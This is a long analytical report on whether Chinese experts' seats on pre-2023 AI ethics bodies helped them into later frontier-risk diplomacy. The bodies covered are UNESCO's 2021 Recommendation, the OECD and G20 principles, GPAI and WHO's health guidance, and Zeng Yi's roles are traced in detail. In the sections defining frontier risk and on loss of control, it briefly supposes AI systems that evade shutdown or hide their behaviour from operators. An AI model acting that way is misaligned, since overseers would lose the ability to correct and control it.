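# Chinese experts in international AI ethics bodies before 2023, and their part in later diplomacy on frontier AI risk

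## The bodies, how experts were chosen, and what counts as standing

Between 2017 and 2022, United Nations agencies, groups of governments and technical standards committees wrote the first international texts on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). The one adopted by the most countries was the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, a non-binding text that the member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, approved in November 2021. Scholars, engineers and officials from China helped write some of these texts but not others. In 2023 governments began separate diplomacy about the most capable AI systems and the severe harm they might do, and some of the same Chinese experts took part. Their early seats may have given them an international reputation that got them the later ones. Whether that is right depends a good deal on how each body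 chose its experts, because a seat that a government fills as it likes is little evidence of the holder's reputation abroad.

### Three kinds of forum and the ways in

Some forums exist to produce a text. UNESCO selected experts for its Recommendation in two stages. In March 2020 its Director-General appointed an Ad Hoc Expert Group of 24 independent experts from all of the agency's regions to write a first draft, according to UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021). One of them was Zeng Yi (Yi Zeng in most UN documents), an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Members of such a group serve in a personal capacity and do not formally speak for a government. The draft then went to a committee of technical and legal experts designated by member states, according to *UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (Kaushik, 2021). Around 300 people from 102 member states took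 part at that stage, and Beijing chose whoever spoke for China.

Under the World Health Organization (WHO)'s *Regulations for Expert Advisory Panels and Committees*, the Director-General also appoints the members of the panels from which the organisation draws its expert committees, taking regional balance into account. A candidate from Beijing therefore competes mostly with other candidates from Asia, and a seat reflects nationality as well as merit. Serving in a "personal capacity" is a formal status and does not show how independent a person is of the state, since many Chinese experts work for public universities or academies.

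Summits bring speakers together and usually produce no negotiated text. The main example before 2023 was AI for Good, a series that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, has run since 2017. The organisers choose the speakers, who don't need a government's nomination. Xue Lan, a scholar of public policy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, appeared at the first of these summits, in Geneva. An invitation is fairly direct evidence that somebody abroad thought a person worth hearing, but it is limited evidence of standing because the organisers risk little by inviting someone.

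The members of SC 42, the joint AI standards committee of ISO and IEC, are national standards bodies, which send delegations that often include company engineers. Some other standards organisations let companies join directly. An engineer typically joins a standards committee because an employer or national body wants a say in the standard and will pay for years of meetings.

### Why China wanted seats

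The State Council, China's cabinet, set out its aims for AI in July 2017 in the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The best-known goal was to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan also committed China to taking an active part in the global governance of AI and deepening cooperation on international rules. The state would encourage Chinese companies to join or lead the writing of international standards, partly to promote Chinese AI products overseas.

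On 17 June 2019 the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance, which Xue Lan chairs, put these aims in ethical terms by issuing eight principles for "responsible AI". Its members included Zeng Yi and executives from the online retailer JD.com and the facial-recognition company Megvii. In the seventh principle, the committee called for international dialogue and a broad consensus on governance, "with full respect for each country's principles and practices" (DigiChina, *Translation*, 2019).

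Officials in Beijing also speak of "discourse power", roughly the ability to set the terms in which others discuss a subject. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* (2021), published by MERICS, a German research institute on China, linked this goal to Chinese academics' exchanges with foreigners. But it warned against treating all such exchanges as the state's work, since many scholars had their own reasons for wanting contact across a worsening political divide. A Chinese expert's seat on an international body could serve a national aim even if the expert had earned it through their own work.

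### Where China had no seat

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of market democracies with 36 members at the time, adopted its AI Principles in May 2019. The Japan Times (2019) called them the first international guidelines for AI. According to the OECD (2024), an expert group of more than 50 people did the preparatory work in four meetings between September 2018 and February 2019.

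According to the participant list that the OECD published, most members of the group came with a government delegation. Others represented business, trade unions, civil society or the technical community through standing advisory bodies, and thirteen were invited experts, including Jack Clark of OpenAI and Verity Harding of DeepMind. Russia had two members, Singapore one and the United Arab Emirates one, although none of the three countries belonged to the OECD. The list shows no members for China, and no Chinese ministry, company or university is among the outside contributors whom the OECD thanked at the end.

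So non-membership cannot fully explain China's absence. MERICS thought China's absence from the OECD principles unsurprising because they stress democratic values and human rights. That is a plausible partial explanation, but it does not easily account for the two Russians, or for what Beijing did a few weeks after the principles appeared. It is also possible that the OECD asked and China declined, or that nobody asked, and a list of participants cannot show which.

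The trade and digital ministers of the G20, which includes China, met in Tsukuba, Japan, on 8 and 9 June 2019. In their statement, the G20 (2019) ministers committed themselves to a human-centred approach to AI, guided by a non-binding annex of "G20 AI Principles". Its five principles are the OECD's, on inclusive growth, human-centred values, transparency, safety and accountability. In a session recorded in the Internet Governance Forum's *OF #39 Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Yoichi Iida, the Japanese official who had led the talks, described the two sets as identical. The G20 kept even the clause asking developers and users of AI to respect "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values", so the vocabulary alone did not stop Beijing from agreeing. However, the G20 (2019) "supports" the five principles in the annex but only "takes note of" the OECD's five recommendations to governments,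 on matters such as research funding and international cooperation.

The deal became easier when negotiators described the G20 text as "drawn from" the OECD's work instead of "based on" it, as an earlier draft had. They made the change, according to Science|Business' *Step by step, world leaders strive to find consensus on AI development* (2019), because China, Russia and other non-members did not want to seem to endorse an OECD statement. Senior Japanese officials travelled widely to collect support, and the G20's leaders approved the principles at the end of June. Iida later said that reaching agreement with the Chinese government too had been personally impressive.

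The episode did very little for Chinese experts, since a government's endorsement of a set of principles does not in itself make any of its citizens better known. Officials accepted a text that others had finished, and neither Science|Business nor Iida mentioned a Chinese scholar in the negotiations.

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a body for applied projects on responsible AI, was more openly political. Fourteen countries and the European Union founded it in June 2020, without China. In the UK government's *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), they invoked their "shared democratic values". The United States had joined late and with China in mind. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (2020), an opinion article published shortly before the launch, contrasted the partnership with the Chinese Communist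 Party's use of AI against its critics. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, told the Associated Press that shared democratic principles were needed to counter China's record, in a story Daily Excelsior ran as *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China*.

GPAI's rules for individuals were looser than its rules for countries. GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022) required a state to endorse the values in the OECD principles, after which existing members assessed its conduct, including how far it grounded AI in human rights. Experts served as individuals, could nominate themselves and did not have to come from a member country, though they too had to support the OECD values. The rules therefore allowed a scholar in Beijing to apply, but that scholar would have had to ask a council of foreign governments for a place in a body that Washington had promoted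 as an answer to China. In 2021, MERICS listed GPAI among the prominent initiatives without Chinese participation.

With the OECD and GPAI out of reach, Chinese experts found openings mainly in UN agencies and standards committees, where China or its companies already had membership rights. Kratsios complained in the same interview that Chinese technology companies were trying to shape standards on facial recognition and surveillance at the UN. China still prefers the UN. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, an essay critical of Beijing, notes that the Chinese government's 2025 action plan calls the UN the "main channel" for AI governance. The experts' personal reputations are hard to measure because the Chinese state was also present in most of the bodies where they sat before 2023.

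### The ethics agenda and frontier AI risk

Frontier AI risk is the risk of severe harm from the most capable general-purpose AI systems, including loss of human control over them. Examples would be a model that effectively helped an amateur make a biological weapon, or one that evaded its operators' attempts to shut it down.

The ethics agenda of 2017–2022 dealt mostly with particular systems that did a particular job badly or unfairly, such as a recruitment program that marks women down or a camera that identifies people who never agreed to it. The remedies were designed for such cases. Under the G20 principles, people should know when they are dealing with an AI system and be able to challenge a decision that harms them, and those who build or run a system should manage risks "including privacy, digital security, safety and bias". *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (Daly,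 Hagendorff and colleagues, 2019) listed self-driving cars, facial recognition, algorithmic discrimination and autonomous weapons as typical topics of the field, and its own survey covered only narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task. Chinese representatives put more weight than most on economic development. At the session where Iida spoke, a commenter giving China's view said that the country's new principles had much in common with the OECD's, and then turned to AI as a means of reducing poverty.

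The two agendas overlapped slightly. In the last of its eight principles of June 2019, the Chinese expert committee called for continued research to anticipate "potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI", but this was one sentence in a list mainly about fairness, privacy and responsibility. The G20 text is less explicit about more advanced systems, although its provision that AI should be safe throughout its life could be read as covering them.

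An expert who had spent 2020 working on data protection had no obvious technical claim to a seat in talks about loss of control in 2023. If such an expert was invited, a general reputation for AI governance may well have been the reason. If an expert had already published on the dangers of advanced AI, those publications could explain the invitation even without an earlier seat on an ethics body.

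### A test for carry-over

Standing here means recognition abroad that leads others to invite, appoint or cite a person as an authority. Carry-over occurs when standing gained in a pre-2023 body helps explain a later role in frontier-risk diplomacy. Three kinds of evidence can support a claim of carry-over: the same person appears in both periods, a later appointment cites the earlier role, and comparable people without such an earlier role did less well in later diplomacy.

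Reappearance is the easiest evidence to establish and the weakest, because an expert may have gained both seats for the same reason, such as seniority, good English or the confidence of the Chinese government. Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, for example, both sat on the national expert committee, which Xue chaired. A foreign organiser who wanted to understand Chinese AI policy in 2023 had good reason to contact Xue whether or not he had ever spoken in Geneva. There may also have been only a handful of Chinese specialists who regularly worked with foreigners on AI governance, in which case the same names would recur even if organisers never considered who had served on earlier bodies.

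A citation of the earlier role is more direct evidence of why an expert was chosen, but most citations come from biographies, which appointees often write themselves and which tend to list everything. A mention of UNESCO in a biography shows that somebody thought the role worth including, but doesn't show that the role caused the invitation. A statement from the people who made the choice would be much better evidence. So would published selection criteria that included this kind of experience, or an invitation from a former colleague on the same drafting group.

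Comparing Chinese figures who held early seats with those who did not is the closest available way to estimate what would have happened without the seats. If the seats mattered, people who never held one should have had a harder time getting into the later talks, or should have needed something else, such as scientific fame, a government post or a senior job at an AI company. But there are very few people to compare, and they differ in all these respects at once. The record is also incomplete, since people whom nobody invited seldom appear in it. The comparison can also understate the value of a seat, because an outsider who did well in 2023 shows that an early seat was unnecessary, but the seat may still have helped those who had one.

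How strongly an appointment suggests that an expert has standing abroad depends on who made it. The evidence is reasonably good if a foreign official appointed the expert in a personal capacity and a different foreign body later did the same. If the Chinese government chose the expert for both positions, the appointments more likely reflect its trust in that person.

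## UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, 2020–2021

Audrey Azoulay, UNESCO's Director-General, appointed Zeng Yi to the Ad Hoc Expert Group that drafted the Recommendation. According to his own institute, he later took part in the negotiation between governments as a representative of China. Public drafts from several stages show which ideas close to Zeng's own the experts included in 2020 and how many of them the governments kept in June 2021.

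### Zeng Yi before UNESCO

Zeng is a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing, where he belonged to a centre for "brain-like intelligence", meaning AI modelled on the brain. By late 2018 he was also affiliated with the academy's university and with the Berggruen Institute China Center at Peking University. Some of his early work on ethics compared other people's principles. *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018) collected 27 sets of AI principles from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups. Zeng and his co-authors chose keywords for ten topics, such as privacy, fairness and safety, used software to add words of similar meaning, and counted how many topics each set covered. Most sets did not deal with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could match people at most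 mental tasks, or with superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability. They thought that people drafting AI principles should plan for both. A research centre under China's science ministry supported the study.

The only Chinese text among the 27 was the Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles. Zeng and colleagues dated it to 2018 and credited it to a "HAIP Initiative" with a web address at the Institute of Automation. They did not name the people behind the initiative, so Zeng's authorship is likely but unconfirmed. By their measure, the text was broad but rather thin, covering eight of the ten topics and ranking only sixteenth for keywords.

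Zeng shared the idea behind it. In the same paper, he and his co-authors urged others to move from "human-centered" principles to "harmonious" ones, which would treat both humans and future AI as "cognitive living systems". Two years later, in forum slides that the German Ethics Council put online, Zeng (2020) listed "Harmonious AI" as a separate school of thought, alongside Stanford's "human-centered" AI and the European Union's "trustworthy" AI.

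His part in the Beijing AI Principles is better documented. He was their lead drafter, according to *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, a page from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, which he directs. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research organisation, released the fifteen principles on 25 May 2019. Peking University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry alliance endorsed them the same day. Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for intl cooperation* (2019) presented them to foreign readers partly as a call for international cooperation.

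Most of the fifteen principles could have appeared in a European or North American document, such as those asking developers to respect privacy, dignity and freedom, reduce bias, and make their systems easier to explain and audit. Zeng and his co-drafters also included two less usual principles. "Harmony and Cooperation" called for cooperation between regions and disciplines to avoid a "malicious AI race". "Long-term Planning" called for continuous research on the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence, at a time when few official texts anywhere mentioned either.

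About three weeks later, the science ministry's expert committee, which included Zeng, issued its eight national principles. The first was "Harmony and Human-friendly", in the English version posted by the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2019). Chinese leaders had made "harmonious society" a political slogan in the 2000s, so Zeng was not alone in using the word.

Zeng also served on the WHO's expert group on AI in health. When Azoulay appointed him, he was already known among people who followed AI ethics, which may well have got him the UNESCO seat. The Chinese state had helped build his reputation by supporting his research and putting him on its own committee.

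### How the experts wrote the first draft

Azoulay traced the project to 2018, according to IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021). In 2019 a working group of COMEST, UNESCO's advisory commission on the ethics of science and technology, wrote a preliminary study. UNESCO's General Conference, which includes all member states, used the study as the technical basis for its discussion that November and asked the Director-General for a recommendation within two years.

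UNESCO's staff prepared a briefing for the 24 experts, *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), dated 10 April. The experts were to write a draft together, revise it once after a public consultation and then hand it over. They were "independent when deciding on the content and structure", although governments would negotiate and agree the final version. The staff still proposed three foundational values (human rights, "leaving no one behind" and protection of the environment) and added long tables of possible principles and policies.

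Because of the pandemic, the group met only online, between the end of March and the beginning of May. In about six weeks it wrote a complete text of 111 paragraphs, UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020). The experts kept the three suggested values and added human dignity, trustworthiness and "living in harmony". The group or somebody advising it therefore introduced harmony during those weeks.

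The public consultation ran from June to August 2020. UNESCO received more than 800 responses online, over 500 people took part in regional meetings, and about 500 more attended workshops run by partner organisations. Together they made more than 50,000 comments. The 24 experts began revising in August and produced a new text, UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by 7 September. They can't have considered 50,000 comments one by one in that time, so UNESCO's staff presumably did much of the sorting. An individual member probably had most influence in the spring, when the group had a list of suggestions but no settled text.

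### The governments' turn

UNESCO sent the September draft to its member states for written comments. Forty-eight of them replied, along with two observers, and the staff spent January and February 2021 working the comments into the text. The experts' wording could therefore change for months before any delegation began negotiating.

The negotiators first met online from 26 to 30 April 2021, with Adam Al Mulla of Kuwait in the chair, and covered only a small part of the text. Al Mulla had already persuaded them to discuss only amendments that were substantive and very important to the country proposing them. He then moved the work into informal consultations among 130 experts from 70 countries, who met for more than 40 hours on twelve days over three weeks. They worked from paragraph 26 to paragraph 134, which UNESCO's rapporteur, Immolatrix Linda Geingos of Namibia, counted as 108 paragraphs,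 and discussed over 300 amendments. Some paragraphs took many hours, but delegates often dropped an amendment when nobody else supported it.

The consultations had no power to make decisions, so the formal meeting resumed on 21 June and approved most of the paragraphs one by one. It finished on 25 June with UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), and the General Conference adopted the Recommendation on 23 November.

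The United States had left UNESCO at the end of 2018 and took part only as a non-member observer, so it could comment but had no say in the decision. China was a full member. At GPAI, by contrast, the United States had a seat and China did not. China held none of the offices at the UNESCO meeting. The chair was from Kuwait, the rapporteur from Namibia, and the vice-chairs from Spain, Slovenia, Mexico and Bangladesh.

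### An independent expert and a representative of China

UNESCO described the members of the Ad Hoc Expert Group as independent experts, but Zeng's later role complicates that description. According to *Supporting the Implementation of UNESCO Recommendation on AI Ethics*, published by his institute, the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, Zeng was one of the group's 24 members and then contributed to the intergovernmental consultations "as a representative of China". The institute gives no dates and does not explain whether he led the delegation, spoke for it or only advised it. If its account is right, he was helping to negotiate the text for China within about a year of helping to write it for the Director-General.

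Nothing suggests that this broke a rule. A government preparing to negotiate a text of about 140 paragraphs would want somebody who knew why the experts had written them, and other governments may have made similar use of their own nationals. But a member of the group could also take part without representing a country. According to UNESCO's rapporteur, when delegates worried that a paragraph in the preamble might let ethics displace human rights law, the chairperson of the expert group's bureau explained what the experts had meant and assured the delegates that the group had no intention of replacing law. Somebody representing China, by contrast, had to answer to the Chinese government, whatever they privately thought of the draft.

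Zeng's second role does not show that he took instructions in the first. Azoulay chose him before Beijing did, and Beijing may have picked him because of the knowledge and contacts he had gained in the group. He may also have already been so close to the government, through the national committee and the ministry's support, that the change of title made little difference to how he worked. Both explanations could be partly true.

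Because Zeng held both roles, his UNESCO seat is poor evidence of a reputation separate from the Chinese state. Foreign organisers who later invited him were getting a scholar whom the head of a UN agency had selected and whom Beijing apparently trusted to represent it. For a diplomatic meeting, Beijing's trust may be the more attractive quality. Zeng was among the members of the drafting group whom the Secretary-General appointed to the UN Advisory Body on AI in October 2023, and either quality could have counted in his favour.

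### What happened to "harmony"

Any influence Zeng had on the Recommendation is most likely to appear in the passages that resemble his earlier work. The table compares the experts' two drafts with the text that governments approved.

| | Experts' first version, May 2020 | Experts' revised draft, September 2020 | Governments' text, June 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the value | "Living in harmony" | "Living in harmony and peace" | "Living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies" |
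| Harmonious AI Principles | Named in the preamble | Named in the preamble | Absent |
| Sovereignty over data | Absent | "Data sovereignty", paragraph 46 | "National sovereignty", paragraph 46 |
| Social scoring and mass surveillance | Absent | Absent | Ruled out in paragraph 26 |

The preamble contains the clearest trace of Chinese work. In both of their drafts, the experts listed the Harmonious AI Principles among the initiatives of companies, professional bodies and non-governmental groups, together with the Montreal Declaration and the tenets of the Partnership on AI, an American-based organisation founded by technology companies. It was the only Chinese text on the list. The choice is surprising because the experts left out both the Beijing AI Principles, which China's best-known universities backed, and the national principles, which a ministry backed. Zeng is the most likely person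 to have suggested the text, since it came from his own institute, but the drafts do not show who proposed what.

On 24 June 2021 the negotiators shortened the preamble by moving its long lists of other documents to an annex of the rapporteur's report. The annex includes every initiative from that part of UNESCO's September draft except the Harmonious AI Principles, so somebody must have removed them separately. Over the same months, the list of intergovernmental work gained two groups to which China did not belong: GPAI and the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights on the internet.

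A government that wanted the text to include less from China and more of the democracies' own projects could have asked for all three changes. But a UNESCO official tidying the list might also have cut the reference because few delegates would recognise it, and the rapporteur gives no reason. The only explicit mention of work from Zeng's institute was removed while, by the institute's account, he was representing China in the talks.

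The value called "living in harmony" appears to come from Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people are persons only through their relations with others. When the United Kingdom asked during the negotiations where the content of paragraph 23 came from, UNESCO's rapporteur traced it to Ubuntu and cited three writers on the subject. The value might otherwise be taken for a second trace of Chinese influence, because harmony was Zeng's theme and a favourite word of Chinese officials, and it was not among the values that UNESCO's staff had suggested.

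The central idea of paragraph 23 is that every human belongs to a greater whole. The experts had already written the sentence stating this idea in May 2020, under "Living in harmony", so the value had an African source from its first appearance. The word "harmony" might still have come from Zeng, or from another member with a similar tradition in mind, but it is also common in writing about Ubuntu, and nobody has shown that it came from China.

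By June 2021 the words "harmony" and "harmonious" no longer appeared in any of the three paragraphs under the value. The experts had wanted people to seek "harmony with the natural environment", but the governments' version referred to "care for others and the natural environment". "Harmonious coexistence" became "coexistence". The governments' version omitted the experts' phrase about "tending towards consensus with others". The revised value also requires that AI should not undermine "freedom and autonomous decision-making".

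These edits moved the passage away from language that Chinese officials like, but that may not have been their purpose. "Harmony" is vague, and delegates who wanted the text to rest on human rights law had reason to dislike it whatever its origin. The change may also have come before the negotiators met. At the end of April 2021, GPD, a group that works on human rights and digital policy, objected in *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* that the draft then under discussion called for AI to ensure "just" societies without defining the term. That sounds like the new version of the value, though the experts had also used "just" elsewhere.

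Data sovereignty, which stayed in the text, fits Chinese policy better. In September 2020 the experts added a passage on the right of states to regulate data generated in or passing through their territory, and the governments kept a modified version. Beijing had argued for years that states should control the internet within their borders. So had Russia, and by 2020 European politicians were also talking about digital sovereignty. The passage suited Beijing, but it is weak evidence of Chinese influence.

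### Social scoring and mass surveillance

The Recommendation's most quoted sentence, that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes", is in neither of the experts' drafts. Social scoring usually means rating people on their general behaviour and treating them better or worse as a result. In paragraph 26 of their September 2020 draft, the experts wrote that the AI method chosen should be proportionate to a legitimate aim, respect the document's values, suit the context and have a sound scientific basis, and that humans should make the final decision in matters of life and death. In the June 2021 version, governments slightly strengthened these conditions and added the sentence on social scoring and mass surveillance at the end of the paragraph.

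The sentence probably entered the draft in the spring of 2021. GPD did not mention it in its long critique of the April draft, but its August review of the finished text listed among the improvements that the Recommendation "now" referred to these uses and called for their prohibition. The April session did not reach paragraph 26, and the informal consultations that followed began with it. A government therefore most likely proposed the sentence as an amendment, although UNESCO's staff could have added it when they revised the draft at the start of the year. UNESCO's rapporteur does not name a sponsor or mention any dispute about it. This evidence does not support crediting the experts as a group, including Zeng, with the sentence.

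China accepted the sentence along with the rest of the Recommendation, which all 193 member states approved. This committed it to little. The text is not binding, and at Russia's request the negotiators had added the words "on a voluntary basis" to the paragraph asking states to apply it. Paragraph 26 defines neither social scoring nor mass surveillance, so a government can argue that its own cameras and databases are ordinary policing. Paragraph 11 also allows states to limit human rights where the limits are lawful, necessary and proportionate. China had likewise accepted the G20's reference to "democratic values" in 2019. At UNESCO it accepted a passage linking transparency to more "democratic" societies, a word the experts had not used there.

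Journalists quickly compared the sentence with China's practice. The South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm* said that UNESCO was encouraging "quite the opposite" of what China does. It pointed out that China had the world's largest surveillance system and, according to the British research firm Comparitech, 16 of the world's 20 most surveilled cities. That ranking shows how closely the authorities watch people, but not how much of the surveillance relies on AI. Still, surveillance on this scale is hard to reconcile with a plain reading of the sentence.

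UNESCO avoided the comparison. Gabriela Ramos, the official who presented the guidelines, called these technologies invasive and contrary to human rights but named no country or company. IPS noted that some UNESCO member states were known to use AI to watch minorities and dissidents, but it didn't name them either. UNESCO officials admitted only to "difficult conversations" on the way to agreement, without saying what these were about or who had found them difficult.

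The South China Morning Post quoted no Chinese official in reply. Since UNESCO had not accused China of anything, Beijing could stay silent without conceding the point, and could also mention the AI ethics guidelines it had issued about a month earlier. Zeng's institute welcomed the Recommendation as a "world effort" and volunteered to help carry it out. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance set out four projects to do so: an online service for checking AI products against ethical principles, a collection of cases in which AI serves the UN's development goals, a tool that links world heritage sites, and an observatory for the carbon efficiency of AI. None of the four deals specifically with surveillance or social scoring. A scholar at a state academy in Beijing would have taken a considerable risk by choosing those subjects, so the omission is weak evidence of what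 Zeng himself thinks of the sentence.

### Objections on the record

The rapporteur's report is the best public record of who disagreed with what in 2021, and it attributes no objections to China. Russia and Iran appear on almost every page. Russia disliked the term "gender diversity", doubted that a provision on whistle-blowers meant anything under its own law, and thought UNESCO was giving itself too large a role in evaluating states. Iran wanted a condemnation of "unilateral coercive measures", the usual diplomatic term for sanctions imposed without UN approval. Together they tried and failed to make the provisions on open data subject to domestic legislation and to delete a reference to the precedence of human rights.

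Other countries had narrower complaints. The UK and Singapore would have preferred the privacy wording from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Singapore also feared that a requirement to share code or datasets could harm privacy, intellectual property and cybersecurity. Japan did not want to rule out future discussion of legal personality for AI systems. Poland and Morocco regretted that the text referred to "constitutional practice" rather than constitutions.

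States that lost an argument could ask the rapporteur to note their concern, and many did. China is not named among them, which suggests that Chinese officials had no strong objection on any point they lost and found the final text tolerable.

But we can't conclude from the report that China was passive, or that it agreed with everything. Geingos named the states behind many of the positions, but she credited others only to "some" or "a few" member states. A few unnamed states supported Iran's proposal on coercive measures, and China, which has long opposed such sanctions, could have been one of them. It could also have been among the few unnamed states that repeatedly asked for more references to "peace, security and stability". The report also leaves most of the 300 amendments unattributed. And China could have shared the concerns of Russia and Iran, which readily argued for domestic law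 and against outside evaluation, but left the objections to them to preserve goodwill.

For the same reason, the report doesn't show what Zeng did as a representative of China. He may have defended passages he had helped to write, conveyed instructions from Beijing, or mostly listened. The report doesn't name him, but it names hardly any delegates apart from those who held office.

### Loss of control

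The Recommendation has very little on loss of control, which later became a central worry in the diplomacy on frontier AI risk. The experts came closest to the subject in the paragraph on safety and security (paragraph 40) of their first version, from May 2020. They called for continuous support for "strategic research" on the risks of different ways to "realize long-term AI", to avoid "catastrophic harms".

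The paragraph resembles Zeng's earlier work. In 2018 he and his co-authors called for "long-term strategic design" for AGI and superintelligence, and the Beijing AI Principles call for "continuous research" on their potential risks under the heading "Long-term Planning". The similar vocabulary suggests that he may have contributed to the paragraph, and he was probably one of the few members who had published on the subject. But other people concerned about advanced AI used similar language at the time, and nothing in the drafts connects him with the paragraph directly.

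By September, the experts were still asking governments to support strategic research, but only on "potential safety and security risks of AI technologies" in general. The passage no longer mentioned "long-term AI" or "catastrophic harms". Governments had not yet edited the text, so the experts must have dropped the idea themselves or let UNESCO's staff drop it, perhaps because commenters found it speculative or did not know what "long-term AI" meant.

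The governments' text deals with control only in the sense of people handing over decisions. Under paragraph 36, people may let an AI system decide or act where that works better, but only people can choose to hand over control, and only "in limited contexts". They keep final responsibility. The governments added that life-and-death decisions should not, as a rule, go to AI systems. In paragraph 26, they also extended the requirement for a final human decision to decisions with effects that are irreversible or hard to reverse. GPD thought this was still too weak and wanted human oversight of any automated decision with legal effects or serious consequences for human rights.

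These rules would help a patient wrongly refused treatment by a hospital's software. They are less useful against a system that hides its behaviour from its operators or resists being switched off, because the drafters assumed that humans could still take back any control they had ceded. For anyone seeking Zeng's advice on such systems after 2023, his 2018 paper and the Beijing AI Principles offered more than the Recommendation he had helped to draft.

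## The WHO health group and the UN digital cooperation panel

In September 2019, six months before UNESCO appointed Zeng Yi, World Health Organization Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus made him a member of a new expert group on the ethics and governance of AI for health. In July 2018, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had chosen a far more famous Chinese figure, Jack Ma of the online retailer Alibaba, to co-chair a panel on digital cooperation. Ma's seat was much more prominent than Zeng's, but Zeng went on to join the UN Advisory Body on AI in 2023, while Ma had no visible part in the diplomacy on AI that began that year.

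### How the WHO group worked

According to WHO, the Director-General appointed the group with the Chief Scientist's support, and two departments of the agency's science division led the project. The experts came from health ministries and from the fields of ethics, digital technology, law and human rights. WHO's *Big data and artificial intelligence* describes their mandate as identifying the ethical challenges of AI, developing principles and an ethical framework, and making recommendations to UN agencies, health ministries, companies and health providers.

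WHO usually says the group had 20 members, but the acknowledgements in its guidance list 21. ITU's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2022), a later edition of the same text, lists the same 21 names. The 21 worked in 17 countries. India, Singapore, South Africa and the United States had two members each, and China had one. The co-chairs were Effy Vayena of ETH Zurich and Partha Majumder of India's National Institute of Biomedical Genomics.

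The membership was spread so widely that WHO would have found it awkward to leave China out, so Zeng may have had few real competitors. He was not a health specialist, but by September 2019 he had led the drafting of the Beijing AI Principles and joined the science ministry's expert committee. Anyone looking for a Chinese scientist who wrote about AI ethics in English would soon have found him.

The work started in October 2019 with a three-day consultation of governments, companies, universities and civil society groups. The main drafting began in 2020 and took 18 months, according to *Global health and big data* (Goodman, Litewka and colleagues, 2023), an account by a member of the group, a colleague and three WHO authors. WHO published the guidance on 28 June 2021, three days after governments finished negotiating UNESCO's Recommendation. Zeng thus worked on both texts at the same time.

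The experts agreed on six principles. AI for health should:

- protect human autonomy;
- promote human well-being, safety and the public interest;
- be transparent, explainable and intelligible;
- foster responsibility and accountability;
- ensure inclusiveness and equity;
- be responsive and sustainable.

Goodman and colleagues describe these as the first international principles written specifically for AI in health. An analysis published as the drafting began had already found 36 other sets of AI principles. Zeng had similarly compared 27 sets in 2018, so he was well qualified for this part of the work, though nothing connects him with it directly.

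The guidance has a section on "the loss of human control", but it covers only clinical care. It comes under autonomous decision-making, next to sections on replacing human judgement and using AI to ration treatment. The concern, much as in UNESCO's text, is that doctors and patients will give up decisions to software, not that a system will resist its operators.

### The only member from China

No other member of the group came from China. Alex Wang of Tencent, a Chinese internet company, presented at one of the expert meetings, and Calvin Ho of the University of Hong Kong was one of the outside reviewers. The eight observers included officials from UNESCO, the OECD and the Council of Europe, but nobody from a Chinese institution.

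There is no public record of what Zeng argued. Goodman and colleagues write that the group "grappled with competing values" and tried to encourage consensus, but they attribute no position to Zeng or anyone else. Zeng's institute, the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, reports in *WHO Guidance on Ethics and Governance of AI for Health* only that he contributed as one of the experts appointed by WHO. Readers can compare UNESCO's successive drafts with his earlier writing, but WHO does not appear to have published any such drafts.

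Ordinary members may also have had less control over the wording than UNESCO's experts did. Rohit Malpani, a consultant, was the lead writer, while two WHO officials led the project and the co-chairs guided the drafting. The other experts could presumably comment and object, but few sentences are likely to be any one expert's work. The result differs noticeably from UNESCO's text on data sovereignty, a subject that matters to Beijing. UNESCO's text links it to the right of states to regulate data, whereas WHO's guidance treats it under "community control of health data". Zeng may have argued unsuccessfully for UNESCO's meaning at WHO, or he may never have raised it.

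After WHO published the guidance, Zeng's institute made an unofficial Chinese translation because there was no official one. The translation was useful to Chinese readers and associated Zeng with the guidance in China, but it is not evidence that he influenced its contents. His seat on the expert committee also brought him little publicity. In *WHO AI Medical Report Pulls Its Punches*, a critique from the Chinese business news service Yicai Global, Wang (2021) called the committee "top-notch", complained that WHO had acted late and wanted updates every six months. Wang did not mention that one of the experts was Chinese.

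### The same experts and a new kind of model

In June 2022 the guidance appeared again, as the first deliverable of a focus group on AI for health that ITU ran with WHO. Such groups prepare material for ITU's standards work but cannot set standards themselves. ITU classed the document as "informative" and allowed its later standards to cite it only in a bibliography. The document had the same two WHO officials as editors and the same list of experts. The reissue may have brought the principles to more engineers, but it was not a new appointment for Zeng. The focus group lasted five years, and WHO has since set up a Global Initiative on AI for Health with other UN agencies, as it describes in *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Health*.

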